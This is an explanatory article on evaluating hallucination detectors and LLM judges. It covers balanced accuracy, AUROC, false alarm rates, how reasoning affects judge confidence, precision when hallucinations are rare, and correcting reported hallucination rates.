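Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call judge A the correct choice. Judge A is the right choice for comparing models, but judge B may be better for other uses. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Because there are 11 times as many harmless responses as violations, one missed violation lowers balanced accuracy as much as 11 false alarms, whereas accuracy gives both errors equal weight. Someone who has to review every flag might accept two extra false alarms per extra catch but not four, and would then prefer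 judge B.

The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro-averaged F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than any a company would consider.

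Detectors with similar balanced accuracy can differ widely in how often they flag faithful sentences. On VeriGray, DeepSeek-V3 and Claim-Conditioned Probability have balanced accuracies of 60.4% and 58.9%, but one flags 0.5% of faithful sentences and the other flags 30%.

### Equal AUROC, different detectors

The measures so far describe a detector at one threshold. AUROC uses the whole range of scores. In symbols, with S_H for the score of a random hallucination and S_C for that of a random correct answer:

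AUROC = P(S_H > S_C) + ½ P(S_H = S_C)

AUROC compares one hallucinated answer with one correct answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. It also needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for large comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses it as the main measure for 16 detectors.

A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on prevalence, and random scores give an area equal to the prevalence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports both areas for models that answer questions about medical images. For one model, 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated. On those answers, the detector RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73, slightly below the 0.765 that random scores would give.

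AUROC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates, including those that no user would accept. Two invented detectors show how much this can hide.

- Detector A scores 60% of hallucinations above every correct answer. It can't distinguish the other 40% from correct answers. A sampling method might behave like this if 40% of a model's errors were ones that it repeats every time.
- Detector B scores every hallucination above 60% of the correct answers. It can't distinguish hallucinations from the other 40% of correct answers, perhaps because it gives the same high score to anything containing a name or a date.

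Among pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, each detector ranks 60% correctly and does no better than a coin toss on the other 40%. Both therefore have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. At a false positive rate of f, A's sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4f and B's is f / 0.4, up to a maximum of 100%.

| False positive rate allowed | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
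| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 30% | 72% | 75% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 29%. A catches more hallucinations below that rate, and B catches more above it. If a company can tolerate flags on only 5% of correct answers, A is better because it catches five times as many hallucinations as B. If the company wants to catch every hallucination and can tolerate flags on 40% of correct answers, B is better. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which detector is better, because each reaches 80% at its best threshold. A does so with 60% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and B with 100% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

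A detector with a higher AUROC can still be worse for a given purpose. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020), on medical testing, states that a larger area under the ROC curve means a better test only if the curves don't cross. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) gives an example in which the detector with the larger area does worse at low false positive rates.

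Comparing the full curves avoids the problem, although *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that this becomes cumbersome with many models. A simpler option is to choose a tolerable false positive rate, α, and report the sensitivity there:

sensitivity at α = P(S_H > t), where t is the threshold at which P(S_C > t) = α

Antivirus companies commonly compare their products this way, according to the anomaly-detection study. Like AUROC, the measure doesn't depend on prevalence, but it doesn't reflect performance at other false positive rates. A compromise is to average sensitivity over false positive rates from 0 to α. When α is 10%, this average is 0.62 for A and 0.125 for B. *D²HScore* (2025) instead fixes sensitivity at 95% and reports the false positive rate. That would be 87.5% for A and 38% for B, so B would appear better.

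Which detector looks better can therefore depend on the choice of α. With the false positive rate capped at 30%, detectors A and B look almost equal. Darshan and colleagues used that cap, and they caution that anyone using their detector should check whether it suits their needs.

### Ability and readiness to flag

An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so its result is a single point on the graph. The point's location depends on both how well the judge separates hallucinations from correct answers and how readily it says yes. Cacioli found that both can differ between models. On trivia questions at the highest temperature tested, Mistral separated its right and wrong answers better than Llama 3 did (1.97 standard deviations versus 1.39), but it also had a higher threshold for treating an answer as wrong.

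The formulas for d′ and c from the previous section can roughly separate how well a detector tells hallucinations from correct answers on VeriGray from how readily it flags them. DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy is 22 points lower than GPT-5's and only three points higher than ReDeEP's. But its d′ is about 1.8, much closer to GPT-5's 2.1 than to ReDeEP's 0.4. Its balanced accuracy is low mainly because it rarely flags anything, with a c of 1.7 compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.

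These figures imply that if all three detectors flagged 6% of faithful sentences, as GPT-5 does, DeepSeek-V3 would catch about 60% of hallucinations instead of 21%, and ReDeEP about 12%. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate is fragile because it assumes normal distributions with equal spreads and depends on about seven false alarms. With 14, the predicted sensitivity would be 50%.

Rewording the prompt can move a judge to a different operating point. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three prompts for checking answers against source documents: a basic one, one with three examples the model had previously misjudged, and a version of the second rewritten by an automatic tool. The specificity and balanced accuracy below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, sensitivity and accuracy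 on one test set, RAGTruth, where about 18% of answers were hallucinated.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, basic prompt | 86% | 80% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude, prompt with examples | 88% | 80% | 63% | 84% |
| Claude, rewritten prompt | 96% | 64% | 54% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 70% | 91% | 67% | 81% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 92% | 27% | 35% | 59% |

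With the rewritten prompt, Claude caught ten more of every 100 hallucinations than with the basic prompt, but it also flagged 16 more of every 100 correct answers. The fine-tuned model has the highest F1, and the rewritten prompt does badly on that measure. But the prompt with examples has the highest balanced accuracy, and the other two Claude prompts come close to the fine-tuned model. The F1 comparison also favours the fine-tuned model because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold, and SelfCheckGPT's, to maximize F1, while a judge that answers only yes or no had no threshold to adjust.

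Detectors with similar accuracy can differ in the kinds of errors they make. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale for deciding whether answers were correct. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but some judges were much more lenient than others, and detailed prompts made judges stricter.

The same detector can also seem too strict in one test and too lenient in another. Lynx 70B missed 61% of hallucinations on VeriGray. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that Lynx 70B caught almost all hallucinations but flagged too much, including refusals and incomplete answers, with precision between 0.36 and 0.57. A default setting that suits one kind of text may not suit another.

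Without trusted labels, we can't tell a better judge from one that just flags more responses. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges checked responses from an AI dental hygiene coach. On the same 200 responses, Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5%. Across all 400 responses, GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge shared, which could be errors the others missed or false alarms.

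### What a fair comparison requires

The most direct remedy is to get a score from every detector. A judge can give a probability instead of a yes or no, or a researcher can ask it several times and use the share of yes answers. Some judges already choose from more than two verdicts. The prompted models on VeriGray used an ordered scale of labels, so Ding and colleagues could vary how much support a sentence needed to be accepted. When they counted only the "explicitly supported" label as acceptance, GPT-5 with retrieval accepted over 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated.

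Calculating AUROC from yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem. With only two possible scores, the ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a single point, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy. The weaker detector in the earlier example, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart, has an AUROC of 0.86 when calculated from its scores. Its AUROC falls to 0.77 when calculated from yes-or-no answers at the midpoint threshold, although the underlying scores are the same.

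*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that gives each token a graded score with LLM judges that only mark tokens as wrong or not. The graded detector had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, beating the best judge on each test by 0.04 to 0.09. The difference in output format could explain a gap of that size.

Once scores are available, researchers can set both detectors to the same false positive rate and compare their sensitivity. If one detector gives only yes or no, they can adjust the other's threshold to match its false positive rate. For example, they could set ReDeEP to flag 6% of faithful sentences and then compare it with GPT-5. The threshold should be set on examples separate from the test examples, as Collot and colleagues recommend, because a threshold fitted to the test data will look better than it is.

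Comparing detectors also requires confidence intervals. GPT-5's sensitivity of 71% on about 300 hallucinated sentences has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 76%, if the sentences are independent. But sentences from the same summary may share a source of error, which would make the true interval wider. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) examines this problem for sensitivity and specificity. When two detectors check the same sentences, counting the sentences on which they differ is more informative than comparing two separate intervals.

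Rankings from small tests can be unreliable. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on answers from two small models. Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama-3.2-3B, with an AUROC of 0.69, and first on Qwen2.5-3B, with 0.89. A simple measure of word overlap between answers ranked first on Llama, with 0.84. They conclude that the ranking reverses between models, but chance could explain much of the reversal because the intervals on Llama overlapped, at 0.50 to 0.86 for semantic entropy and 0.75 to 0.91 for word overlap.

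Such tests compare detectors less precisely when either hallucinations or correct answers are rare. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) ranked self-evaluation above self-consistency when pooling all 600 responses, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.64. Averaging separate results for each model and subject put self-consistency ahead, 0.69 to 0.63, because it scored 0.93 on commonsense questions, a result based on only five hallucinations. In Mittal and Mittal's test, only five of Qwen's 200 answers were correct, so a single false alarm would change the measured specificity by 20 percentage points, and the test couldn't show how any detector performs at a false positive rate of 5%.

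## Does a judge that reasons first raise fewer false alarms?

An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict is usually more accurate than one that answers at once, but it doesn't reliably raise fewer false alarms. At the default threshold, reasoning makes some models flag fewer correct answers and others flag more. If a user can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of correct answers, the judge that answers at once often catches more hallucinations.

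### Ten judges in two modes

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as judges with and without reasoning. Five were general-purpose models, two from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen2.5. QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length by default. The other two, Lynx 8B and Lynx 70B, were detectors built on Llama 3.

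Each judge read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the source supported everything in the answer. An answer counted as faithful if it did and as a hallucination if it didn't. In the reasoning mode, the judge wrote its reasons and then "PASS" for a faithful answer or "FAIL" for a hallucinated one. In the direct mode, it gave only the verdict. To keep the reasoning models from reasoning in this mode, the researchers started each reply with an empty reasoning section.

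Both modes also produced a score. The researchers wrote the start of the final line themselves, up to the place where the verdict belongs, and read the probabilities the model gave to the two possible next words:

score = p(FAIL) / [p(FAIL) + p(PASS)]

The default threshold is 0.5, which means accepting whichever verdict is more probable. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same kind of score, which ranks answers more finely than the verdict alone. Users of a commercial model can calculate the score only if the provider returns these probabilities.

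The test answers came from HaluBench, a collection of about 14,900 that Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled from six datasets:

- HaluEval supplies about 10,000 answers to general questions, with text from Wikipedia as the source.
- CovidQA and PubMedQA supply 1,000 answers each, based on scientific articles about COVID-19 and on biomedical abstracts.
- FinanceBench supplies 1,000 answers about companies' financial documents, including tables.
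- DROP supplies 1,000 answers that often depend on counting or comparing. In one example, the answer names the Rams as the team with the longest field goal, but the source gives their kick as 41 yards and their opponents' as 42.
- RAGTruth supplies 900 answers that language models wrote in ordinary use of a source text, 160 of them hallucinated.

Half the answers in the other five datasets are hallucinated, and those errors are artificial. For four of the datasets, GPT-4o made a small change to a correct answer so that it no longer matched the source. In the fifth, HaluEval, the errors come from a model prompted to hallucinate.

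### False alarms at the default threshold

Chegini and colleagues published counts of how verdicts changed between modes for two of the general-purpose models, and these counts give both error rates at the default threshold.

| Judge | Mode | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 34.9% | 2.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | 59.9% | 14.7% | 73.1% |
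| Qwen2.5 14B | Direct | 78.4% | 20.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Reasoning | 76.5% | 16.2% | 80.3% |

Reasoning before judging made Llama flag five times as many faithful answers, while Qwen flagged about a fifth fewer. Both became more accurate, so accuracy can rise whether false alarms increase or decrease.

For Llama, reasoning first had almost the same effect as lowering the direct mode's threshold. With a threshold low enough to flag 15% of the faithful answers in each dataset, the direct mode would catch 58.6% of hallucinations, close to the 59.9% caught with reasoning.

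Reasoning improved accuracy most for Lynx, raising it from 71.9% to 83.0% for Lynx 8B. With reasoning, Lynx 8B caught 82.9% of hallucinations and flagged 17.3% of faithful answers at the default threshold. The gain is partly because Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx on 2,400 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o, so the direct mode skips a step the model was trained to take.

A badly placed threshold also explains much of the gap. On HaluEval, Lynx 8B had an AUROC of 0.90 both with and without reasoning, but its accuracy was 84.2% with reasoning and 72.8% without it. At a threshold that flags 15% of faithful answers, accuracy without reasoning would be about 82%. Reasoning improved the scores themselves more clearly on DROP, where AUROC rose from 0.36 to 0.67, and on FinanceBench, where it rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Questions in those datasets often require a calculation or comparison, which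 is hard to do in a single step.

### When only 1% of correct answers may be flagged

Chegini and colleagues argue that a false positive rate like 17.3% is too high for many products. For example, a system that rewrites each flagged answer would waste computing time on good answers and keep users waiting. The team therefore raised the threshold until each judge flagged at most 1% of faithful answers, then measured how many hallucinations it caught. For Lynx 8B, sensitivity fell to 35.4% with reasoning and 46.5% without, a difference of about 110 in every 1,000 hallucinations.

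The other models showed the same pattern. The figures below are averages weighted by dataset size, with a separate threshold for each dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: reasoning | Sensitivity at 1%: direct | Sensitivity at 1%: reasoning | Sensitivity at 15%: direct | Sensitivity at 15%: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 58.0% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
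| Llama 3 8B | 67.2% | 73.1% | 29.0% | 20.9% | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.7% | 79.1% | 46.1% | 28.2% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.8% | 80.3% | 46.1% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.7% | 83.8% | 51.0% | 32.6% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% | 77.4% | 84.8% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 77.9% | 84.2% |
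| Lynx 8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Lynx 70B | 76.4% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 52.7% | 81.9% | 81.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for nine of the ten judges but lowered sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for all ten. At a 15% false positive rate, it raised sensitivity for eight. The ROC curves with and without reasoning therefore cross for most judges. For Lynx 8B, they cross at a false positive rate between 3% and 5%.

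HaluEval heavily influences these averages because it contains two-thirds of the answers. If all six datasets count equally, the average sensitivity at 1% is 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it for QwQ-32B, and 30.0% without and 30.2% with it for DeepSeek-R1. The loss from reasoning nearly disappears for these two judges. It remains for Lynx 8B, which did worse with reasoning on every dataset and averaged 22.7% with it, compared with 32.5% without.

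### Why a stricter threshold doesn't remove the mistakes

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. A judge that answers directly gives many answers middling scores, often including the ones it misjudges. Raising the threshold then removes many false alarms while still catching the hallucinations with higher scores. After reasoning, the judge scores most answers close to 0 or 1, including faithful answers that it wrongly flags.

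To see how the scores became extreme, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each word or word piece and read the score. Their clearest example is from a second task, deciding whether text is safe. A user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. Llama 3 8B initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe. After it wrote that the subject might attract people vulnerable to scams, the probability rose to 99%.

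The average score also rose during reasoning on the faithful answers from HaluEval and DROP that Llama went on to flag. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers selected only cases that ended as false alarms, which require a final score above 0.5. But the selection doesn't explain why the scores finished so close to 1.

A reasoning judge has usually stated its conclusion before it gives the verdict, so the verdict is easy to predict, which helps explain the near-certainty. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict as a transcription of a commitment the judge has already made. The probability of "FAIL" then measures how clearly the reasoning points to that verdict, and gives little indication of whether the reasoning is right.

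Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same problem in three Qwen3 models on commonsense questions and content moderation. They compared training that rewards a correct verdict after reasoning with training on the verdict alone. On one set of commonsense questions, the smallest model reached 73.7% accuracy with reasoning and 68.6% without. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 24 percentage points with reasoning and 7 without. Rewarding correct verdicts didn't correct the overconfidence because the models rarely produced reasoning that ended in a suitably uncertain verdict, so training had little of it to reinforce.

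The harm comes from faithful answers moving up among the most suspicious ones, not from the extreme scores themselves. If every score moved closer to 0 or 1 but the order stayed the same, the ROC curve would not change, and a threshold of 0.999 could replace one of 0.8. When QwQ-32B reasoned about HaluEval, it caught 78.1% of the hallucinations at the default threshold and flagged 5.9% of the faithful answers, or about 295 of 5,000. Raising the threshold until only 50 of those false alarms remained, a false positive rate of 1%, reduced sensitivity to 45.9%. The direct mode caught 66.2% at the same rate.

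Some of these confident mistakes may be correct flags on mislabelled answers. When Ravi and colleagues had annotators check 50 answers from each of four datasets, the annotators agreed with 90% to 96% of the labels. Each of these datasets has 500 faithful answers, so a 1% limit allows five false alarms. If six answers labelled faithful are actually hallucinated, a judge that confidently flags all six will exceed the limit and need a higher threshold. Wrong labels would therefore penalize a reasoning judge for correct flags, although nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain.

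### CovidQA and the average of both modes

Reasoning greatly improved some judges on CovidQA, even at a 1% false positive rate, where QwQ-32B's sensitivity rose from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues also averaged each answer's scores with and without reasoning. The table shows QwQ-32B's sensitivity at the same false positive rate.

| Dataset | Direct | Reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
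| HaluEval | 66.2% | 45.9% | 69.0% |
| CovidQA | 26.6% | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| PubMedQA | 54.0% | 23.6% | 55.0% |
| FinanceBench | 10.2% | 15.8% | 18.0% |
| RAGTruth | 14.4% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| DROP | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| All, weighted by size | 51.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |

The researchers explain the CovidQA result by saying that QwQ made few mistakes there. With reasoning, it flagged 2.4% of the faithful answers (12 of 500) at the default threshold, so a stricter threshold had to remove only seven false alarms. On PubMedQA, it flagged 27.6% (138 of 500), so a stricter threshold had to remove 133.

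This can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning also helped K2-Think, DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models on CovidQA, but it hurt Lynx 8B, which flagged only 4.2% of the faithful answers there. These results are also unstable because there are few faithful answers. Allowing Lynx 8B ten more false alarms on CovidQA, 15 instead of five, raised the share of hallucinations it caught from 57.4% to 93.6%.

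Averaging gave QwQ-32B its best result on every dataset, including 79.2% on CovidQA. It works because the two modes provide different information. Suppose reasoning gives two answers a score of 1, but the direct mode gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.2. The averages are 0.95 and 0.6, so a threshold between those values flags only the first answer. When reasoning scores are all near 0 or 1, averaging changes few verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but the direct scores help rank the flagged answers. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same, at 86.0% with averaging and 85.8% with reasoning alone.

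Averaging adds little computation for anyone already running the reasoning mode, since a direct verdict takes only one more short reply. But it doesn't always give the highest sensitivity. For DeepSeek-R1, averaging raised overall sensitivity at 1% from 51.3% in the direct mode to 55.9%, yet on DROP it caught 8.0% of hallucinations, while reasoning alone caught 14.6%. On the safety task, Qwen2.5 32B had a sensitivity of 33.0% with averaging, compared with 36.1% without reasoning.

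### Other ways to get a score

A judge can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works even when the provider doesn't return probabilities. Chegini and colleagues tabulated the comparison between stated confidence and the probability of the verdict word only for QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets, so it is only indirect evidence about hallucinations. At a 1% false positive rate, the probability of the verdict word gave an average sensitivity of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Stated confidence gave 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and without reasoning it caught nothing on five of the datasets.

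The two kinds of score rank the texts similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. The researchers suspect that stated confidence fails at strict thresholds because the judge uses only a few distinct numbers. If many texts share a confidence of 95, any threshold flags either all of them or none.

Prompting for more certainty improved the reasoning mode's results on the safety task, but didn't close the gap with judging without reasoning. When the researchers told QwQ-32B to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain, its sensitivity at 1% on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Asking Llama 3 8B to argue both sides before deciding raised its sensitivity on another dataset from 15.9% to about 21%, less than half the 44.0% it had without reasoning.

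A more promising score for a reasoning judge may be the share of "FAIL" verdicts it gives when it reasons about the same answer several times. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared agreement across repeated answers with word probabilities in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made word probabilities a worse guide to accuracy in most settings but made agreement a better one in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, the study measured whether confidence matched accuracy, not sensitivity at a strict threshold, and repeated reasoning takes several times as much compute.

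### Do newer models have the same problem?

Chegini and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, and the CovidQA result suggests that reasoning does less harm when mistakes are few. But a stronger judge could be as confident in its remaining mistakes as a weaker judge is in its own.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but compared reasoning with direct answers only in five Qwen3 models. These judges looked for false statements without a source text. Reasoning improved detection in passages with altered facts, and in one example it prevented a false alarm on a sentence that correctly named a film's director. In another part of the test, on descriptions of invented people and things, the judges caught more fabrications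 with reasoning and answered "uncertain" less often. Every one of those descriptions was false, so a judge that just flagged more readily would also have scored higher.

Reasoning first doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked 13 small models to mark answers as correct or incorrect, giving them the right answer for comparison. Eight were more accurate on mathematics when they gave a quick verdict, and eight were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. The gain in accuracy may also shrink as judges improve. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Reasoning made every judge more accurate, by 2.8 percentage points for the weakest and 0.4 for the strongest.

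These newer comparisons measure accuracy, not sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't show whether reasoning still lowers the sensitivity of the strongest current judges when that rate is limited to 1%.

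## How many flags are right when hallucinations are rare?

When hallucinations are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector seems accurate. If 5% of answers are hallucinated and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 30% of its flags are right. The detector's errors also distort any hallucination rate calculated from its flags. A formula from medical screening can correct the rate, but it requires precise estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

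### From error rates to precision

Write π for prevalence. Out of all answers, the detector correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × π and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Precision is the correct share divided by the total:

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. The detector catches 40 of them and also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. It flags 135 answers (13.5%) in total, and 40 of those flags are right, a precision of 29.6%. Of the 865 answers it does not flag, 10 (1.2%) are hallucinated.

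The same detector would look very different on a test set with more hallucinations.

| Prevalence | Share of answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 89% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 67% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 47% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 14% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |

Writing the formula in terms of odds shows what would help:

precision / (1 − precision) = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × π / (1 − π)

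Here the detector is eight times as likely to flag a hallucination as a correct answer, so a flag raises the odds of a hallucination from 1:19 to 8:19. Catching every hallucination at the same false positive rate would raise precision only to 34%. Halving the false positive rate to 5% instead would raise precision to 46%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 4%.

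*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same problem in medical screening and in predictions of violence by people awaiting trial. Major studies of those predictions usually report AUROC but rarely report precision at the threshold in use.

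*HALLMARK* (2026) applies the precision formula to models that check whether references in scientific papers are genuine. If 2% of references are hallucinated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. That implies the model is about twice as likely to flag a hallucinated reference as a genuine one. A more cautious model caught fewer hallucinated references but had higher precision, because its false positive rate was much lower.

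The true prevalence is often uncertain, and it depends on whether we count papers or references. *HALLMARK* cites a count of 53 papers with hallucinated references among 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. That is about 1% of papers, but the share of references would be much lower, since most references in an affected paper may be genuine.

### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews

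*HalluPeer* includes a test at a realistic prevalence. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers under review, without seeing any detector's output. They counted a review as hallucinated if it made a claim that the paper contradicted or didn't support, and found 20 such reviews, a prevalence of 1.7%. In this test, these count as human reviewers' mistakes, but a detector has to find the same kind of unsupported claim that a language model might write.

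| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 100% | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 95% | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 100% | 33.0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 80% | 23.1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 70% | 34.0% | 3% |

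The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught every hallucination in the authentic reviews, but it flagged 272 reviews, and its precision was 7%. When the researchers trained it on reviews from one conference and tested it on NeurIPS 2024 reviews altered to include artificial errors, its precision was 87% and its sensitivity 85%. Those figures and its accuracy imply that about half the test reviews were hallucinated and that the false positive rate was about 13%. With the same error rates, precision on the authentic reviews would have been about 10%. Precision therefore fell from 87% to 7% mostly because hallucinations were rarer in the authentic reviews, and partly because the false positive rate was higher.

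Fine-tuning improved both Qwen3-32B's sensitivity and its false positive rate, but the evidence is much stronger for the false positive rate. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 100% because the model correctly flagged one more review. The false positive rate fell from 29.5% to 22.1%, which is 85 fewer false alarms among 1,141 reviews, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

With only 20 hallucinations, it's also unclear how much more sensitive the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would be than Claude Opus 4.7 in a larger sample. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 100% for Qwen and from 62% to 97% for Claude. The difference in false alarms is clear. Qwen caught three more hallucinations than Claude and raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra catch.

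A precision of 7% can still be useful for screening. A random selection of 272 reviews would contain about five hallucinations, while the 272 that Qwen flagged contained all 20. An editor could read those and skip the other 889. *HalluPeer* suggests having a person or a stronger model check the flagged reviews, but a stronger model can miss errors that Qwen caught. If Claude made the final decision and gave the same verdicts as before, it would miss three of the 20.

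A separate check also found low precision. The researchers ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, inspected 200 consecutive flags, and confirmed 11 (5.5%). In one, the reviewer wrote that a study used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2. Some false alarms came from reviewers repeating exaggerated claims made in the papers.

### What the errors do to a reported rate

Developers often report a model's hallucination rate as the share of its answers that a judge flags. In the worked case, they would report 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. A judge's errors also shrink differences between true rates, so halving the true rate to 2.5% would lower the reported rate only to 11.75%.

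Missed hallucinations lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so it can be either too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two effects cancel. They count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and their specificity is sensitivity. In the terms used here, the reported rate is right when

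π = false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

For the detector in the worked example, the reported hallucination rate matches the true rate on average only when about 33% of answers are hallucinated. The reported rate is too high when fewer answers are hallucinated and too low when more are. A detector with a 10% false positive rate will on average report a rate of at least 10%, even for a model that never hallucinates.

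False flags and misses can also cancel out by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 of the 1,161 peer reviews, which matches the true number, but three of its flags were wrong and it missed three hallucinations. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's flags would have given a hallucination rate of 23.4%, about 14 times the true one.

A detector that misses too many hallucinations can make them look much rarer than they are. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a title as hallucinated if the relevant catalogue didn't contain it. This was hard to decide because the same item can have several names. Human checks implied that about 51% of the recommended toys were missing from Amazon's catalogue, but a common text-matching rule flagged only 6% of the same items. The rule accepts any title that contains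 all the words of some catalogue entry, so a short entry can match many invented titles.

### Correcting the rate

If we know the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, we can work backwards from its flag rate, the share of answers it flags. Solving the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate gives

π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The numerator subtracts the flag rate that would occur without any hallucinations. The denominator is Youden's J, the measure of detector quality introduced earlier. In the worked example, the formula gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%, which is the true rate.

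The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the detector's true specificity is 87%, but its owner believes it is 90%. The detector then flags 0.80 × 5% + 0.13 × 95% of answers, or 16.35%. The corrected rate is (16.35 − 10) / 70, or 9.1%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%. If specificity were really 93%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. A three-point error in sensitivity would hardly matter, since a true sensitivity of 77% instead of 80% would give a corrected rate of 4.8%.

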